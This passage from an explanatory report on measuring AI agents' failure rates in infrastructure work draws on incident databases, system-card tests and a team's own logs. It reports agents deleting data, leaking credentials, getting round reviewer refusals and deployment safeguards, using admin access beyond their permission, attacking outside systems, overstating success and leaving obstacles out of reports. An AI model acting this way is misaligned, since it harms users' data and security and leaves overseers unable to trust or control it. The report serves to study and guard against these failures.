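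The records include only 27 cases from January to November 2025, but the number rose sharply from December. People were also giving agents far more work, as the growth in agents' infrastructure pull requests on GitHub shows, so the increase in incidents doesn't mean that each task became riskier. Halamish and Tokarev link the increase to the spread of coding agents.

Failures that are hard to notice are much less likely to be recorded in an incident database than obvious ones. When a company's records vanish, customers notice within hours, and a founder's angry post about it can attract press coverage. A password in a log may harm nobody for months, and the company may never find it. Halamish and Tokarev believe that exposed secrets and excessive permissions are heavily under-reported, partly because companies that contain a leak quickly have no reason to announce it.

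The 65 deletions and 22 exposures in Cyera's collection don't show that agents delete data three times as often as they leak it. Ganesan notes that GitGuardian's scans of public code found 2,117 valid secrets in MCP configuration files in 2025. That is 96 times the number of exposures in Cyera's whole collection, from one type of file. People probably wrote many of those files themselves, so the two counts don't measure the same thing, but the gap is too wide to treat Cyera's ratio as reliable.

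Duplicate reports can inflate the count. The article describes three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $47,000 each time. One involved a research pipeline built with the programming library LangChain, one a "multi-agent system", and one a program that made 2.3 million requests over a weekend. Because the bills are identical, at least two of these may be the same story retold by different websites.

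An incident record can also preserve an early account of events. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had recovered the data a month before their article appeared. They also repeat the *Financial Times* sources' account of the AWS outage but leave out Amazon's reply.

Their collection ends in May 2026. The AI Incident Database has since added the July case in which Claude Code emptied a website's live database through Prisma. AI developers have also started to publish records. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These reports help for the same reason as the public databases, but they don't give a failure rate either, because nobody knows how many tasks agents worldwide completed without incident.

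### OpenAI's workplace tests

For each major model, AI developers publish a system card describing its abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several tests of whether the model does only what it is permitted to do, and compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

One set of tasks takes place in workplace applications such as email, project management and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks treacherous, with ambiguous instructions, resources that look alike and complicated permissions, but every task has a safe solution. The models did the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default. The table shows the percentage of bad outcomes.

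| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Service disruption | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Astra did much better than Sol, and the policy helped Sol far more than Astra. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs behind these rates, so a reader can't tell how high the true rate could be when the result is 0.0%. The rows also seem to have different denominators. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions without the policy was 38.0%, twice its overall rate, which is possible only if OpenAI calculated it from a smaller set of tasks.

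Two other tests begin just after something has stopped the agent, which is when the PocketOS agent went wrong. In one, an automated reviewer has refused a command. Astra never tried to get round the refusal. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup.

In the other test, the obstacle comes from the working environment, for example an "AccessDenied" error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. An agent whose cloud role is too narrow for its task will often get this error, so the 19% is probably the most relevant number in the card for a team that manages infrastructure. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off safeguards that would have stopped some of the attempts.

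The same card includes tests of Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Results from hacking exercises may not carry over to database work, but here an explicit limit greatly reduced the attacks without eliminating them.

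### A simulation with 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI's largest test is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, cut off each conversation before its final turn, and had Sol and Astra each produce a new one. Another model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitor model then graded each result from 0 to 4.

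Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples are deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling a monitoring system and uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Grade 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model reached it.

Astra received 34 flags of grade 3, or 0.063% of tasks, which is roughly one flag in 1,600 tasks. Sol received 73, or 0.135%. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and about 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so chance does not explain the difference.

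Some of the flagged cases resemble routine infrastructure work. A user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another user wanted an emergency change deployed from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. In another case, a staging system blocked Astra from adding test users in the normal way, so it used an administrator's connection to write them directly into the database.

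Minor problems were far more common. Astra received a grade 1 or 2 flag in 13.62% of tasks, often for overstating its confidence or success. It also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, although it improved in most other categories.

The 0.063% rate may understate how often failures occur in real use. The monitor judged each model by its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating details there. Each task also covered only one turn, and an agent has more chances to overstep in a long session. OpenAI's employees may write clearer or vaguer requests than the average developer, which could skew the rate in either direction.

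OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarized in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of these tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. An agent that does this might report that a migration is finished without mentioning that the backup before it failed.

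### What the tests leave out

Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. The agent tests summarised at the front of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mostly concern malicious users and hidden instructions, rather than mistakes an agent makes while carrying out an innocent request.

Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes laboratory results harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result. A model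 may behave better because it suspects it is being tested, or it may delete a database because it thinks the database is fake.

In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra voiced a suspicion that it was in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI tried to correct for this by removing the tasks in which either model did so, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but the correction can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without saying so.

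None of these tests covers all three failures in infrastructure work. Ji and colleagues came closest to that work with their operations tasks, but they tested mostly small models.

| Test | Misread instruction | Plain text exposure | Unapproved action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, operations tasks | Wrong object changed in 75.1% of runs with a vague target | Not measured | Counted when the agent changed more than the request covered |
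| OpenAI, workplace tasks (Astra, with policy) | Part of the difficulty, but no separate figure | 4.5% for misdirected data of any kind | 0.0% destructive, 0.0% weakened security |
| OpenAI, coding simulation (Astra) | Not measured separately | Part of the 0.063%, if the agent uploaded the credential | Most of the examples behind the 0.063% |

The results range from less than 0.1% to 75.1%, mainly because the tests measure different things. Ji and colleagues wrote prompts designed to elicit mistakes, while OpenAI replayed requests its staff had made. A team therefore should not use a figure from the table as an estimate of its own rate.

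### Counting a team's own failures

A team that uses agents every day already produces most of the evidence it needs. For each task, it should keep the user's request, the model's name and version, the environment, the final plan, every command that changed something, and the approver's name.

Ganesan's authenticator design provides a useful model for recording individual actions. Each entry records the agent, the person under whose authority it acted, the action, the target and the outcome, including the reason for any refusal. Anything reported by the agent's own software is labelled as such. Teams can partly achieve this now by giving the agent its own cloud role and using the provider's activity log. They should strip passwords from the saved requests and commands so that the log doesn't leak credentials too.

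The failures need different denominators, because an agent can't leak a password in a session where it had no way to reach one.

| Failure | What to count | Divide by | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Tasks in which the agent changed something other than what the user meant | Tasks in which the agent changed anything | A random sample of finished tasks, with the user's help |
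| Plain text exposure | Tasks that left a credential readable somewhere new | Tasks in which the agent could reach a credential | Scans of transcripts, pipeline logs, commits and settings files |
| Unapproved action | Changes outside the request or the permission given | All changes the agent made | The cloud provider's log, compared with requests and approvals |

The sample for misread instructions has to be random, because a team that examines only the tasks someone complained about will miss every error that nobody has noticed.

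An agent's incident rate can look misleadingly low if it includes work in which an incident was unlikely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. After a fourth incident turned up, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one per 120 million. This rate is about 2,500 times lower because most of the added transcripts came from work in which such a break-in was never likely, not because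 Claude had become safer.

The fourth incident also shows that incidents may have occurred even if a search finds none. It was in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed, although Anthropic was looking for this kind of event. A team can test its search by planting a few fake passwords in old logs and checking how many the scanner finds.

### Near misses

The team should count near misses separately from incidents and note what stopped each one. A near miss occurs, for example, when a policy rule rejects a plan that would destroy the customer database.

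Suppose an agent makes 2,000 changes in a year and causes no incidents, but policy rules block 14 unwanted deletions and reviewers catch another 5. The incident rate is zero, but the agent attempted 19 unwanted deletions, or about one per 105 changes. If a manager then proposes dropping the reviews because nothing ever goes wrong, the 5 deletions that only the reviewers caught are a reason to keep them.

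A refused action is a near miss only if it was outside the user's request. If the role for the checkout task lacks a permission the task needs, the agent will be refused while doing exactly what the user asked, so someone has to decide which kind of refusal it was. If an agent tries the same forbidden command six times in a row, that counts as one near miss.

### What 300 clean changes prove

If the checkout team properly checks all 300 changes an agent has made and finds no failures, the result suggests that the agent is safe but doesn't prove it.

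If each change has a probability *p* of failing, and the changes are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an agent makes 300 changes without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent that fails once in a hundred changes would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of getting through 300 without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of clean changes is a quick way to get nearly the same limit.

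At a rate of 1%, the team should expect 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 failures over the next 2,000 changes, and the actual number would usually be between about 12 and 29. The true rate may well be much lower than 1%, and the team may see no failures at all, but its 300 changes are too few to rule out 20 failures.

| Changes without a failure | Highest rate still compatible with them | Expected failures in 2,000 changes at that rate |
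|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

These figures hold only if the team notices every failure. If its checks catch only half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean changes doubles to about 2%, or up to 40 failures in 2,000 changes.

The changes also have to be comparable with the ones the team wants to predict. Three hundred new labels on staging servers provide very little evidence about a production migration. Changes that share a possible cause of failure are not independent either. If an agent made 50 changes in one session, with the same instruction file and the same correct idea of which account it was in, they are closer to one success than to 50, because a wrong idea about the account could have spoiled them all.

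Failures also differ in severity. Twenty mislabeled servers take an afternoon to fix, while one deleted database can make a company lose its customers. For the most harmful actions, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure. No team will ever collect that many, so the only practical answer is to remove the agent's permission to take those actions.

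Small teams also have little time to build a record with one model before the next is released. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, eleven weeks later. A team that makes 100 changes a month would have completed about 250 without a failure by then, and would have to start counting again with the new model.
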